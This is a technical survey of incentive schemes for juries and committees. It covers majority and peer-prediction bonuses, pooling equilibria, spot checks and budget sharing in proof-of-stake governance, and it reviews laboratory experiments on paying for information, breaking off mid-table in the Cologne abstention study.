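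A juror is cheaper to motivate when her colleagues are more accurate. Suppose the designer pays her for matching one colleague, and her own precision is 0.75 at a fixed cost of 0.1. Her expected pay must be 1.10 if the colleague is right 60% of the time, 0.50 if the colleague is right 75% of the time, and 0.35 if the colleague is right 90% of the time. Asking one expert for more precision can therefore reduce the total wage bill. Azrieli proves that if a designer can motivate experts to acquire some set of signals, the same is true of any more informative set. Azrieli's 2019 draft of *Monitoring experts* attributes a designer's failure to asking the experts for too little rather than too much.

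This favours a few well-informed experts over many poorly informed ones, and the signals of the few are also more useful. Azrieli proves that for a given average precision, signals of unequal precision are more useful than equal ones. For example, two experts with precisions of 7/8 and 5/8 are more useful than two with 3/4, who are more useful than three with 2/3. With an even prior, the best decisions based on these signals are right 87.5%, 75% and 74.1% of the time. Good contracts may therefore treat identical experts differently, asking one to do most of the work and using another mainly as a check.

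There can also be a limit to how many experts are worth hiring. However little an expert learns, her expected pay is at least half of C′(0), the marginal cost of information when she has none. If C′(0) is positive, a large group of barely informed experts is therefore very expensive. With C(x) = x²/2 + x, hiring more than six experts is never best, whatever the decision.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

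A bonus for voting with the majority gives uninformed jurors a reason to vote even when abstaining would protect the verdict. In the three-juror example, a juror who guesses while the other two are attentive expects to earn 0.55 from the bonus of 0.8, but would earn nothing by abstaining.

Even jurors who care about the verdict may vote without information to collect the bonus. In the earlier example with one informed juror and one abstainer, a third who votes by coin toss lowers accuracy from 75% to 62.5%. If she values a correct verdict at 1, she loses 0.125 by voting. But she is on the winning side 75% of the time, so any bonus above 0.17 more than makes up for the loss. She would therefore still abstain at a bonus of 0.05, which is enough to keep jurors who care attentive, but would vote at the 0.8 that outcome-neutral jurors need.

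### When one verdict is more likely beforehand

So far, both verdicts have been equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. Now suppose 80% of defendants are guilty, q is still 0.75, and a juror earns the same bonus for matching a random colleague on either verdict.

If her colleagues vote informatively, a juror with an innocent signal has to guess what the chosen colleague saw. The defendant is still guilty with a probability of 57%, so the colleague has a guilty signal with a probability of

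0.57 × 0.75 + 0.43 × 0.25 = 0.536.

She therefore does better to vote "guilty". Every juror reasons this way, so no one reports an innocent signal. Jurors then have no reason to acquire a signal, and the jury convicts every defendant and is right 80% of the time.

The designer can correct this by paying more for agreement on the unlikely verdict. A juror with an innocent signal expects her colleague to vote "innocent" with probability 0.464, so a match on "innocent" must pay at least 0.536/0.464 = 1.15 times as much as a match on "guilty". A juror with a guilty signal expects her colleague to vote "guilty" with probability 0.712 and "innocent" with probability 0.288, so if the ratio exceeds 0.712/0.288 = 2.47, she will vote "innocent" as well. Between these limits, jurors who have signals will vote informatively, and the majority is right 84.4% of the time.

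The bonuses must also cover the cost of acquiring the signal. If that cost is 0.1, the cheapest pair of bonuses is 0.875 for a match on "guilty" and 1.625 for a match on "innocent", a ratio of 1.86. Each juror's expected payment is then 0.67, compared with 0.50 under an even prior.

Paying the same bonus for agreement on either verdict becomes expensive well before it stops working. If 70% of defendants are guilty, a juror with an innocent signal will still report it under equal bonuses. But an attentive juror matches an attentive colleague 62.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the 60% for a juror who always votes "guilty". The bonus would therefore have to be 4 to make attention worthwhile, at an expected cost of 2.50 per juror. Bonuses of 0.76 for agreeing on "guilty" and 1.14 for agreeing on "innocent" would also make jurors attentive, at an expected cost of 0.56 per juror.

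If jurors can choose how much to learn, Azrieli finds that the cheapest contract pays more for a match on the likelier verdict when the prior is only slightly skewed. With C(x) = 1.6x² and a target precision of 0.75, this holds until the prior probability of guilt reaches 62.5%. Paying for agreement on the likelier verdict is a cheaper way to motivate jurors to work, but when the prior is more skewed, the designer has to worry more about jurors who would vote for that verdict without looking at the evidence.

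To set the right ratio between the bonuses, the designer must know the jurors' prior beliefs, which may differ from the designer's own. Suppose the designer sets bonuses of 0.875 for agreeing on "guilty" and 1.625 for agreeing on "innocent", for jurors who think 80% of defendants are guilty, but one juror thinks only 60% are. She expects an attentive colleague to vote "innocent" 45% of the time, so she can earn 0.73 by voting "innocent" without looking at the evidence. Being attentive would earn her only 0.64 after subtracting her effort.

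The improvement from 80% to 84.4% is also modest for the effort it takes. Together, the three jurors' effort to be attentive is valued at 0.3, so the improvement justifies it only if a correct verdict is worth about 7 in total to everyone it affects. The court could make better use of the same votes by acquitting only if all three jurors vote "innocent", because the defendant is still more likely to be guilty when only two of the three signals point to innocence. It would then be right 87.2% of the time. This rule would not change how outcome-neutral jurors vote, because their pay depends on matching a colleague and not on the verdict.

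In this example the designer pays jurors to vote against their own beliefs, since a juror with an innocent signal still thinks guilt more likely. The designer could try to pay for sincere votes instead, but Beccuti and Schneider prove that when the prior is skewed, no payment rule in their model makes sincere voting strictly the best choice for every combination of efforts. For example, if the prior probability of guilt is 80%, jurors whose precision is below 0.8 sincerely vote "guilty" whatever their signals. A juror with a precision of 0.85 should sincerely follow her signal, but if all her colleagues are below 0.8, their votes contain no information that could confirm it. The amount she earns from each vote therefore doesn't depend on her signal. She will follow her signal both ways only if the two votes pay equally, and then she has no strict incentive to follow it. The theorem still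 allows strict incentives at the efforts that jurors choose in equilibrium.

### Paying jurors who care about the verdict

According to Beccuti and Schneider, Persico's work on committee design also includes large transfers to members who agree with the others' votes. In *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada credit such payments with making members acquire full information. They called the payments "huge" in a 2020 draft of the paper. But the payments need not be large. In the three-juror example, a bonus of 0.05 is enough if jurors value a correct verdict at 1.

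That small bonus works only if the jurors still care. The 2020 draft cites evidence that high payments can crowd out other motives, and recommends keeping payments as low as possible for this reason. If a bonus of 0.05 led jurors to treat the case only as a paid task, they would stop being attentive, and the designer would have to raise the bonus to 0.80 to make them attentive again.

Gersbach and colleagues object to paying committee members according to their individual votes. The designer would have to know how each member voted, which is a problem where ballots are secret or members worry about their careers. Such payments can also punish a member who worked hard but received a misleading signal. Gersbach and colleagues instead base payments only on the margin of the vote, so every member receives the same amount. The rest of the population shares the cost equally, so the scheme needs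 no outside money.

The draft shows how a shared reward can motivate individuals. Suppose members can learn the truth for certain at a finite cost, and all receive a reward if the vote is unanimous. If the others know the truth, one member's error cannot change the verdict, but she loses the reward. She therefore learns the truth too, provided the reward is at least C′(1/2), the marginal cost of the last increment of precision. The scheme needs at least three members, because a committee of one is always unanimous.

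In the draft's example, a committee of five has the cost function C(x) = 3x³ + 2x². Full information (x = 1/2) costs each member only 0.875, but the reward has to match the marginal cost of the last and most expensive bit of precision, C′(1/2) = 4.25. In a population of 1,001, the other 996 people would each pay about 0.02 to fund the rewards. The same reward also allows a second equilibrium, in which each member is right only 74% of the time and the committee is right 88.5% of the time. Unanimity is less likely there, so the reward gives members less reason to learn more.

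Doubling the reward removes this second equilibrium. More generally, Gersbach and colleagues find rewards that make full information the only symmetric equilibrium, but in large committees the amount they prove sufficient nearly quadruples with every two members added. Three fully informed members already decide perfectly, so a larger committee only adds expense. The proof assumes that uninformed members vote according to their worthless signals, which rules out agreeing on an answer without acquiring information.

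The published article shows that even when full information is impossible, suitable rewards can bring accuracy close to 100% as the population grows, with a committee that makes up a shrinking share of the population. The article also describes a version in which everyone keeps the right to vote. The committee votes first, and the others see the result and confirm it without acquiring information of their own.

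### Sharing the cost of information

The community can reimburse members directly if it can verify what they spent on learning. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2025) suggest in *Do we need a (large) committee?* that this is realistic where a committee records the time members spend learning.

In the 2020 draft's version of this idea, 21 people share all information costs equally, so a member who spends 1 on information pays less than 0.05 of it. With C(x) = 30x², a single decision maker would be right only 51.7% of the time if he paid the whole cost, but 85% of the time if all 21 people shared it. With costs still shared among all 21, accuracy falls to 73% for a committee of three and 69% for a committee of 21, because each member learns less as the committee grows.

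Gersbach and colleagues conclude in the 2025 article that a small committee, often a single person, is best if the population is large enough or the marginal cost of information satisfies a technical condition. A large committee may be better if a little information costs little but information is costly overall. Martinelli's large electorates also do well in this case. Because sharing costs does not require comparing votes, a committee of one can be best here, whereas the unanimity reward needed three members.

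However, cost sharing only makes information cheaper. An outcome-neutral member gains nothing from learning and still bears a small part of the cost, so she learns nothing. Members also have a reason to overstate their costs if the community cannot verify them.

### Betting on the margin

The schemes above assume the designer knows a lot about the jurors' evidence and costs. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, ask what a planner can achieve without that knowledge but with an unlimited budget. People choose between two options and do not know how much each would benefit them, but they can find out at a finite cost.

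Under strong simplifying assumptions, the proposed mechanism is a majority vote in which each participant predicts the margin before voting. The planner pays participants for accurate predictions, not for voting with the winning side. The payment rule makes it best for them to report what they truly expect, and the planner can make the payments as large as necessary.

The bet gives participants a reason to learn about their own interests. If a participant thinks the option that is better for her is likely to be better for others too, finding out which option that is will help her predict the margin, and she gives up money if she doesn't. The bets also lead participants to keep learning until their remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another, so the mistakes cancel out in a large group.

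Camara and colleagues prove that mechanisms of this general kind choose almost the best option in favourable equilibria. In every equilibrium, they do at least as well as choosing the option that looked better beforehand. If 80% of defendants are guilty, this second result guarantees only 80% accuracy, which the court could achieve by convicting everyone. With an even prior, when a guarantee is most needed, it guarantees no more accuracy than a coin toss.

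They also prove that money cannot always buy informed answers. The result concerns market research, where a firm wants to predict demand for a product its customers do not yet understand. A similar bet lets the firm estimate the product's average value to customers. But if the firm wants to know how many people would buy at a given price, no mechanism, however much it pays, can guarantee that every equilibrium gives an estimate at least as good as the one the firm could have made without asking anyone.

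## Theory and simulation: majority rewards that also pay uninformed agreement

A bonus of 0.8 for voting with the majority can keep three outcome-neutral jurors attentive, but it also pays them if they all vote "guilty" without opening the file. A juror whose two colleagues always vote "guilty" is sure to get the bonus by doing the same, so she gains nothing from reading the file. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all jurors vote the same way whatever their signals.

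With an even prior, q = 0.75 and an attention cost of 0.1, the same bonus supports at least four equilibria:

| What all three jurors do | Pay minus effort, per juror | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Pay attention and follow their signals | 0.55 | 84.4% |
| Pay attention and vote against their signals | 0.55 | 15.6% |
| Toss coins | 0.60 | 50% |
| Vote "guilty" | 0.80 | 50% |

The equilibrium the designer wants is tied for the lowest pay. Raising the bonus above 1.6 makes attentive jurors earn more than jurors who toss coins, but it does not solve the problem, because the advantage of pooling over attention also grows with the bonus, from 0.25 at a bonus of 0.8 to 0.40 at 1.6. Paying only for unanimity costs the designer least, but it makes pooling relatively more attractive, because attentive jurors then keep only 0.25 while jurors who pool still keep 0.80.

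Jurors can pool only if they expect each other to choose the same verdict. Strangers who cannot talk may find this hard if both verdicts seem equally likely, although a shared habit such as "when in doubt, acquit" would be enough. If everyone knows that 80% of defendants are guilty, a guilty verdict is the obvious choice.

### Jurors who learn from past votes

In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) study jurors who don't care about the outcome and whose pay depends on the fraction of the jury that voted as they did. Unlike the jurors discussed so far, some of these jurors become less accurate when they work harder. In the main example, effort e costs e, and it raises a well-informed juror's probability of forming the right opinion to 1 − exp(−e)/2 but lowers a misinformed juror's to exp(−e)/2.

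Jurors do not know which kind they are, but they can compare their opinions on past cases with the votes of others. A juror will vote for her opinion in the next case if her past opinions usually matched those votes, and against it if they usually clashed. A misinformed juror can therefore be as useful as a well-informed one if the past votes were mostly right.

Let G, the pay gap, be how much more a juror expects to earn by voting for the right verdict than for the wrong one. A small initial effort raises a well-informed juror's chance of being right by half of what the effort costs, so when G is positive, she works only if it is greater than 2. Her best effort is then ln(G/2), which makes her right with probability 1 − 1/G. With a gap of 4, for example, she spends 0.69 on effort and is right 75% of the time. If the others tend to vote for the wrong verdict and G is below −2, she works as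 hard as she would for a positive gap of the same size but votes against her opinion.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that making no effort is an equilibrium whatever the payments. When the other jurors make no effort, they vote at random, so both verdicts pay the same on average and G is zero.

They also prove that every equilibrium has a mirror image, in which jurors make the same effort but reverse their votes. Every pattern of matching votes is as likely as before, so nobody's expected pay changes, but a jury that was right 90% of the time is now right only 10% of the time. No payment that depends only on how many votes match can rule out the reversed equilibrium.

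Even so, these proofs understate the difficulty. In this model, a juror who makes no effort forms an opinion by tossing a coin and can only vote with that opinion or against it. She cannot choose to always vote "guilty", so the best-paid equilibrium in the table above cannot arise.

### The cheapest payments for a chosen accuracy

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach next look for the cheapest payments that support each juror voting for the right verdict with a target probability x. With 100 jurors, the designer sets the pay of a juror whose vote matches 1% of the votes, 2%, and so on up to 100%. Expected pay and the pay gap are both linear in these 100 payments, so a linear programme finds the cheapest schedule.

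For the effort function above, the pay gap must equal 1/(1 − x), and expected pay must at least cover the cost of effort. A further constraint guarantees that in every equilibrium all the jurors lean towards the same verdict. A schedule satisfies this constraint if pay never falls as more votes match.

Payments may be negative, so the designer can charge every juror a fixed fee without changing the gap. The lowest possible average payment per juror therefore equals the juror's cost of effort, which is 0.69 for a target of 75%. Many schedules achieve this minimum, including one that pays each juror in the majority 1.69 and fines the others 2.31. These schedules are equally good solutions to the linear programme, but the choice between them matters once jurors start to adjust their behaviour.

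### Simulated juries

To see which equilibrium jurors might reach, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated juries of 100 over 50 rounds. In an opening round, every juror made the same fixed effort and voted for her opinion. In each later round, jurors saw how the others had just voted and chose the effort and vote that would have been best against those votes.

When jurors in the majority received a flat bonus, verdicts were mostly random for bonuses up to about 2.5. Above that, the pattern changed sharply, and the jury was almost always right if enough jurors were well informed and almost always wrong if too few were.

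The effort condition alone would put this transition at 2. The rest of the difference probably comes from rounds in which the majority is wrong by chance. With a bonus of 2.5, each juror votes for the right verdict 60% of the time, and the majority of 100 such jurors is wrong in about 2% of rounds. The jurors then try to match the wrong verdict in the following rounds, until chance reverses the majority again. At least one such reversal is likely in 50 rounds. With a bonus of 3, each juror votes for the right verdict 67% of the time, and a reversal happens less than once in 1,000 rounds.

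Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also simulated a rule under which the majority shares a fixed award and the minority shares an equal loss. The transition then came at an award of about 60. This fits the same explanation, because at that award, if 100 jurors split 60 to 40, each winner receives 1 and each loser pays 1.5, a gap of 2.5.

The share of well-informed jurors matters only in the opening round, since misinformed jurors later learn to vote against their opinions. But that round largely determines which of the two mirror-image equilibria the jury reaches. If 60 of the 100 jurors are well informed and everyone starts with an effort of 1, the first majority is right about 95% of the time. With a starting effort of 0.1, it is right only about 58% of the time. The first majority is equally likely to persist in later rounds whether it is right or wrong.

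The schedules from the linear programme did badly when the target was near 75% and about half the jurors were well informed. Jurors made almost no effort, and the results got worse as the number of rounds increased. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach trace this to the shape of the schedules, which were nearly flat around an even split. The good equilibrium existed but was unstable because a close vote reduced the reward for effort, which led jurors to work less and made the next vote closer still.

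Results improved considerably when the pay gap could exceed the amount needed for the target instead of having to equal it. The jury then did well for any target if more than three quarters of its members were well informed. The schedule that pays 1.69 and fines 2.31 has no flat stretch around an even split except at the tie itself, and it costs no more on average, so cheap payments can be stable.

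These results assume that jurors begin honestly. The simulated jurors also could not pool on "guilty", and they learned after a single round how much the right vote would have paid, which real jurors would have to infer from a record of similar cases. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach acknowledge that the transition would be hard to locate in practice because it depends on how effort affects real jurors' accuracy.

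### Spreading a fixed budget over more people

The total cost of a fixed bonus rises with the size of the jury, but many organisations have a fixed amount to spend. Birmpas, Lazos and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Schemes and Committee Sizes in Proof of Stake Governance*, consider representatives who attract more delegated votes by working harder, and who always vote as their signals indicate. A precision of 1/2 + x costs a × x. If n representatives share a budget B in proportion to the votes delegated to them, each chooses

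x = (B/a) × (n − 1)/n².

In a large committee, x therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. As in Triossi's model, this decline is too fast for the added voters to offset, so the committee's accuracy tends to 1/2.

Beccuti and Schneider prove that changing the payment rule does not help if all the representatives make the same effort. With an even prior, the committee's advantage over a coin toss is at most B/a times the probability that n − 1 coin tosses come out even. For B/a = 1.2, this gives:

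| Representatives | Precision of each under proportional sharing | Committee right under proportional sharing | Upper limit under any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 100% |
| 21 | 55.4% | 69.4% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 51.2% | 59.4% | 59.6% |
| 1,001 | 50.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

If one option is more likely to be right beforehand, the advantage that vanishes is the one over simply choosing that option.

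A designer can avoid this limit by concentrating the money on a few people. Birmpas and colleagues propose paying B/k to each representative who attracts at least 1/k of the delegated votes. They show that in every equilibrium without random choices, exactly k representatives work, all equally hard. With k = 3 and B/a = 1.2, the committee is right between 86.2% and 97.2% of the time, even with 1,001 candidates. Three representatives under proportional sharing also reach 86.2%, so much of the benefit comes from having fewer people share the budget. As in the attention game, the model does not determine which three will work.

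Birmpas and colleagues also ask how many representatives a given budget should support. They prove that a group is never more accurate than one person whose x equals the group's total. One representative is therefore best if the cost of x is linear, or if each additional unit costs less than the one before.

If costs rise steeply, several representatives can do better than one. With a cost of x⁴, a budget of 0.01 can buy one representative who is right 81.6% of the time or three whose majority is right 83.3% of the time. Above a budget of about 0.025, one does better than three. Comparing only one and three can be misleading, though. With a cost of x^2.5 and a small budget, three representatives do worse than one, but eleven do slightly better than one.

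The most economical committee may be too small for any of these payments to motivate it. A lone representative holds all the delegated votes however little she works, so the threshold rule gives her no reason to work hard. Rewards for agreement don't give her one either, because she has no colleagues to agree with.

### Paying only a large enough winning side

Proportional sharing pays representatives the same whichever way they vote. Beccuti and Schneider's alternative gives the budget only to the winning side, and only if that side includes more than half of the representatives. Its members share the budget in proportion to their delegated votes. Without the headcount condition, one representative with most of the delegated votes could outvote everyone else and take the whole budget.

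The conditional rule gives representatives a strict incentive to vote sincerely whenever they all make the same positive effort. This is consistent with Beccuti and Schneider's theorem about skewed priors.

The conditional rule can also make representatives work harder. In an example with three representatives, an even prior, B = 1.2 and a = 1, each one's precision rises from 76.7% under proportional sharing to 81.7%, and the committee's accuracy rises from 86.2% to 91.2%. The designer's spending doesn't change, since each representative still receives 0.4 on average, but the additional effort reduces each one's net payoff from 0.133 to 0.083. The conditional rule also has another equilibrium, with the same effort and accuracy as proportional sharing, which all three representatives would prefer.

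The more accurate equilibrium depends on what representatives expect to happen if one of them changes her effort. In Beccuti and Schneider's construction, some of these changes lead everybody else to vote for rejection regardless of their signals, and this threat keeps each representative working. The gain also depends on committee size. With the same budget and 21 representatives, Beccuti and Schneider calculate slightly less effort under the conditional rule than under proportional sharing.

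Pooling also remains possible. If everyone else votes to reject, a lone dissenter earns nothing, so she votes to reject too. In the three-person example, representatives who pool still work hard enough to reach a precision of 76.7%, because effort attracts delegated votes, but they ignore what they learn. Each keeps 0.133, more than in the most accurate equilibrium. Representatives' effort therefore doesn't show that they are casting informed votes.

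### Comparing votes across many cases

The remedies for pooling that theorists have studied most use more information than agreement on one case. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses votes in other cases to estimate how often two people would agree without any effort, and subtracts that estimate from their reward.

In the simplest version, a juror gains a point if she and a colleague agree on a case they both judged. She loses a point if her vote in a second case matches the colleague's vote in a third. Two jurors who always vote "guilty" each gain one point and lose one, so they earn nothing. Jurors who toss coins also earn nothing on average, since they agree on the shared case no more often than on unrelated ones.

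Attentive jurors with q = 0.75 and an even prior agree 62.5% of the time on a shared case and 50% of the time on unrelated cases. The difference gives them an average of 0.125 points per case, so a point must be worth at least 0.8 to cover an effort of 0.1.

This rule also works with skewed priors, without separate bonuses for the two verdicts. If 80% of defendants are guilty, attentive jurors still agree on 62.5% of shared cases but now also on 54.5% of unrelated ones. They therefore earn 0.08 points on average, so a point must be worth 1.25. The designer needs only a rough limit on how skewed the prior might be to set the value of a point.

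Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if jurors cannot tell the cases apart before studying them, no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works and votes informatively. Making no effort is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing. A third equilibrium, in which everyone works but votes the opposite of what they find, pays as much as the first. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss it as unnatural and risky, which seems fair for jurors who have no way of agreeing to reverse their votes.

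A later paper, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), gives a rule under which four cases are enough to make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when there are two possible signals, as long as jurors treat every case alike. A juror who sees all her cases at once might instead let her vote in one case depend on her votes in others, for example to avoid voting "guilty" too often. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) shows that under another rule of this kind she cannot gain by doing so if her colleagues treat every case alike.

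### Agreement on the wrong thing

Jurors can probably tell cases apart to some extent without effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a student who grades an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. People can easily coordinate on such features, even if they are unrelated to quality.

Suppose half of all case files are longer than ten pages, and jurors vote "guilty" on those and "not guilty" on the rest. They agree on every shared case but on only half of the unrelated ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so they get 0.5 points per case. If each point pays 0.8, they earn 0.4 for no work, while attentive jurors earn 0.1, which is just enough to offset their effort.

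Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every payment rule that uses only the jurors' reports when the designer does not know how the evidence is distributed. Such a rule cannot distinguish useful evidence from an irrelevant feature that everyone can see, and for each rule there are circumstances in which all the jurors would be better off reporting the irrelevant feature.

A designer who knows the distribution can sometimes do better. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjust the payments for a single question so that truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium. But the people in their model already have their information, and a court would rarely know so much about its jurors' evidence.

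### Cases with known answers

Gao and colleagues prefer having a trusted evaluator check some of the cases. Suppose a court checks one case in ten and jurors do not know which. It pays 4 for a right vote in a checked case and a flat fee, or nothing, in the rest. Attention raises a juror's chance of being right by 25 percentage points, so it raises her expected pay by 0.1 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.1, just enough to cover her effort. Her colleagues' votes do not affect her pay, so she gains nothing by coordinating with them through pooling, mirror images or long files.

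Adding a majority reward in the unchecked cases would make matters worse. If an attentive juror's two colleagues always vote "guilty", she loses the bonus of 0.8 in half of the unchecked cases by following her signal. The court would have to check about 36% of cases, instead of 10%, before she would follow her signal rather than vote with them. Even making universal attention pay better than pooling would require checking about 22%.

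Gao and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide range of agreement payments. Adding them to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed, provided that jurors can coordinate on an irrelevant feature and would earn more by doing so than by reporting the truth if effort were free. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that this condition already assumes the agreement payments are equivalent to zero spot checks, so it is "no wonder" that they do not help. The objection is logically correct, but it does not show that jurors lack such features, and experiments would have to show whether jurors use them.

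Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful when there are many cases. Gao and colleagues disagree, partly because they define waste differently. They minimise the number of checks and treat the payments as free, which suits a teacher who hands out marks. A court that paid 40 for each right vote it checked could check as few as one case in a hundred, but most jurors would then work for a long time unpaid. The checks must also be reasonably accurate. If the evaluator is right only 90% of the time, the bonus in the first example has to rise from 4 to 5.

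### Secret ballots

If jurors can see earlier votes, they can pool without a convention by waiting and copying the side that is ahead. Beccuti and Schneider therefore suggest hiding the votes until a common deadline while still showing who has voted. Voters could submit sealed commitments and open them afterwards, but the rules must specify what happens if someone who dislikes the way the count is going refuses to open hers. Alternatively, a group of trustees could hold the key and decrypt all the votes together.

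Secrecy prevents jurors from copying each other, but they can still all vote for a verdict that everyone expects beforehand. One person can also still vote under several names. In Beccuti and Schneider's example, someone who controls 60% of the voting weight in a committee of three splits it among three identities. The committee then seems to have five members, and this person has a majority by both weight and headcount. The headcount condition therefore works only if somebody checks who the members are.

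### Honest colleagues and jurors who care

*Accord* (2026) describes a system that pays jurors for matching the final ruling. It argues that voting honestly is a juror's best response if she believes that the others are independently better than random at recognising the right answer. The argument therefore assumes that she expects other jurors to vote honestly, and it depends heavily on how many do.

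Suppose some jurors always read the file and follow their signals, while the rest vote "guilty" without reading it. If the bonus is for matching one random colleague, a juror who doesn't care about the verdict will read the file and follow her signal only if more than 80% of her colleagues do, however large the bonus.

A few honest jurors can help much more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If everyone else guesses or always votes the same way, only agreement with an honest colleague earns anything on average, so the others have a reason to start working. The designer does not need to know who the honest jurors are. Dasgupta and Ghosh stress that any share of honest jurors is enough, but a small share requires large payments. If one colleague in twenty is honest, a point has to be worth 16 instead of 0.8 before the first guesser will work. Honest jurors also help little when the others coordinate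 on the length of the file, because breaking that habit again requires more than 80% of colleagues to be honest.

Having every juror care somewhat about the verdict helps more. In the three-juror example, a juror who values a right verdict at 1 needs a bonus of only 0.05 to stay attentive. With that bonus, she expects 0.78 if all three are attentive and 0.55 if they all vote "guilty". At the smallest bonus that keeps jurors attentive, they do better by all being attentive than by pooling whenever each values a right verdict at more than about 0.52, or roughly five times the cost of attention. Pooling is still an equilibrium, because a juror whose two colleagues vote "guilty" cannot change the verdict and would lose her bonus by voting differently. But jurors who value a right verdict this much would all prefer that everyone be attentive, whereas outcome-neutral jurors prefer pooling.

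## Laboratory experiments on buying information and abstaining

Jurors who care about the verdict need only small payments to stay attentive, and some may need none. Experimenters test how much people learn without such payments by charging for evidence and giving every group member the same reward when the group decides correctly.

### Drawing a ball from a hidden jar

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the model in which everybody has to vote, with 368 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 25 rounds, a computer sorted the students into new groups of 3, 7 or 13 and assigned each group a red or a blue jar with equal probability. The students did not know which colour their group had. For a fixed price of 5, 8 or 25 cents, a student could draw one of the ten balls in the jar and see its colour in private. In most sessions seven of the balls matched the jar's colour, so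 the signal had a precision of 0.7, and in the others all ten matched. The students then voted for red or blue, and every member of the group received a dollar if the majority chose the right colour.

The table compares the results with the symmetric equilibrium.

| Precision | Group size | Price | Bought (predicted) | Bought (observed) | Group right (predicted) | Group right (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
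| 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 100% | 69.5% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58.2% | 78.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27.2% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 82.5% | 81.5% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 44.7% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 95.0% |

Students bought more information than predicted in five of the eight treatments, less in two, and almost exactly the predicted amount in one. When noisy signals cost 8 cents, accuracy rose from 64.5% in groups of three to 76% in groups of thirteen, much as Condorcet would have expected, although adding members was predicted to destroy the group's accuracy.

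The extra purchases helped the groups. In groups of seven where information cost 8 cents, the average student earned about 67 cents a round after paying for it, but would have earned 50 cents if nobody had bought any.

The table makes the students look further from equilibrium than they were. In five treatments the predicted rate is 0% or 100%, so every mistake moves the average away from the prediction. In the other treatments, the observed rate is within 11 percentage points of the prediction.

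This also matters for one of the paper's main conclusions. With perfect signals, purchases fell significantly as groups grew from three to seven, and Bhattacharya and colleagues conjecture that people understand free riding better when evidence is certain. But groups of seven bought at nearly the same rate whether an 8-cent signal was perfect (55.6%) or noisy (51.4%). The main difference was in the predicted rate, which is 44.7% for the perfect signal and zero for the noisy one. The two kinds of signal differ mostly in the groups of three, where students bought perfect signals much more often than noisy ones.

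The pooled data from all sessions do show free riding, with students buying information less often in larger groups and at higher prices. But when signals were noisy, free riding was much weaker than the theory predicts.

### Why students bought more than they should have

The students may have settled into roles, with some always buying information and others never buying it. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not test this well, because equilibria with fixed roles predict nearly the same purchase rates as the symmetric equilibrium. In groups of seven at a price of 5 cents, for example, five of the seven members would buy, or 71%, compared with 67% in the symmetric equilibrium. The constant reshuffling of groups also made such roles hard to coordinate.

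Perhaps some students ignored their colleagues and bought as if they were deciding alone. A lone student gains 20 cents from a noisy signal, so she should buy at 5 or 8 cents but not at 25. The 25-cent sessions tested this explanation. The purchase rate fell to its lowest level, 27%, but not to zero, and an eighth of the students in those sessions bought in every round. The explanation also can't account for the groups of three that bought too little at the lower prices.

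Mistakes can explain errors in both directions. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose badly now and then, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and allow for the mistakes of others. How cheap the mistakes were can be worked out from the observed purchase rates, which determine how often a vote was pivotal:

| Group size and price (precision 0.7) | Average gain from buying, after paying | Bought |
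|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 5 cents | +4.2 cents | 69.5% |
| 3 members, 8 cents | +1.5 cents | 58.2% |
| 7 members, 5 cents | −0.4 cents | 76.7% |
| 7 members, 8 cents | −2.5 cents | 51.4% |
| 13 members, 8 cents | −4.3 cents | 46.3% |
| 3 members, 25 cents | −15.1 cents | 27.2% |

With one exception, students bought signals less often when the signals were worth less to them. In a group of thirteen, a student who bought a signal against her own interest lost about four cents, which is easy to overlook.

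The exception, groups of seven at 5 cents, is serious. When Bhattacharya and colleagues fit one level of error to all the noisy-signal sessions, their model predicts that 51% will buy information in these groups, but 77% did. They prefer a version that adds risk aversion, which can raise or lower purchases, because it fits significantly better overall. But that version still predicts only 52% for these groups, and this gap makes up about four fifths of its remaining squared error.

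The combined model matches almost every rate if each treatment gets its own parameters. This is weak evidence for the model, because it uses two free parameters to fit one purchase rate, and the estimated risk aversion varies tenfold between groups of students from the same university. Mistakes probably explain a good part of the pattern, but we cannot tell from these data how much of the rest is due to risk aversion and how much to students who thought they were deciding alone.

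### Voting without having looked

Whereas the Pittsburgh students had to vote, *The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013) compared compulsory voting with a rule that allowed abstention. The 220 subjects in Cologne played in groups of three or seven, for 30 rounds under each rule. A signal had a precision of 0.75 and cost 25 points, which was 12.5% of the 200 points each member received for a right decision.

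| Group size and rule | Bought (predicted) | Bought (observed) | Group right (predicted) | Group right (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, may abstain | 32% | 35% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| 7, may abstain | 12.5% | 27% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
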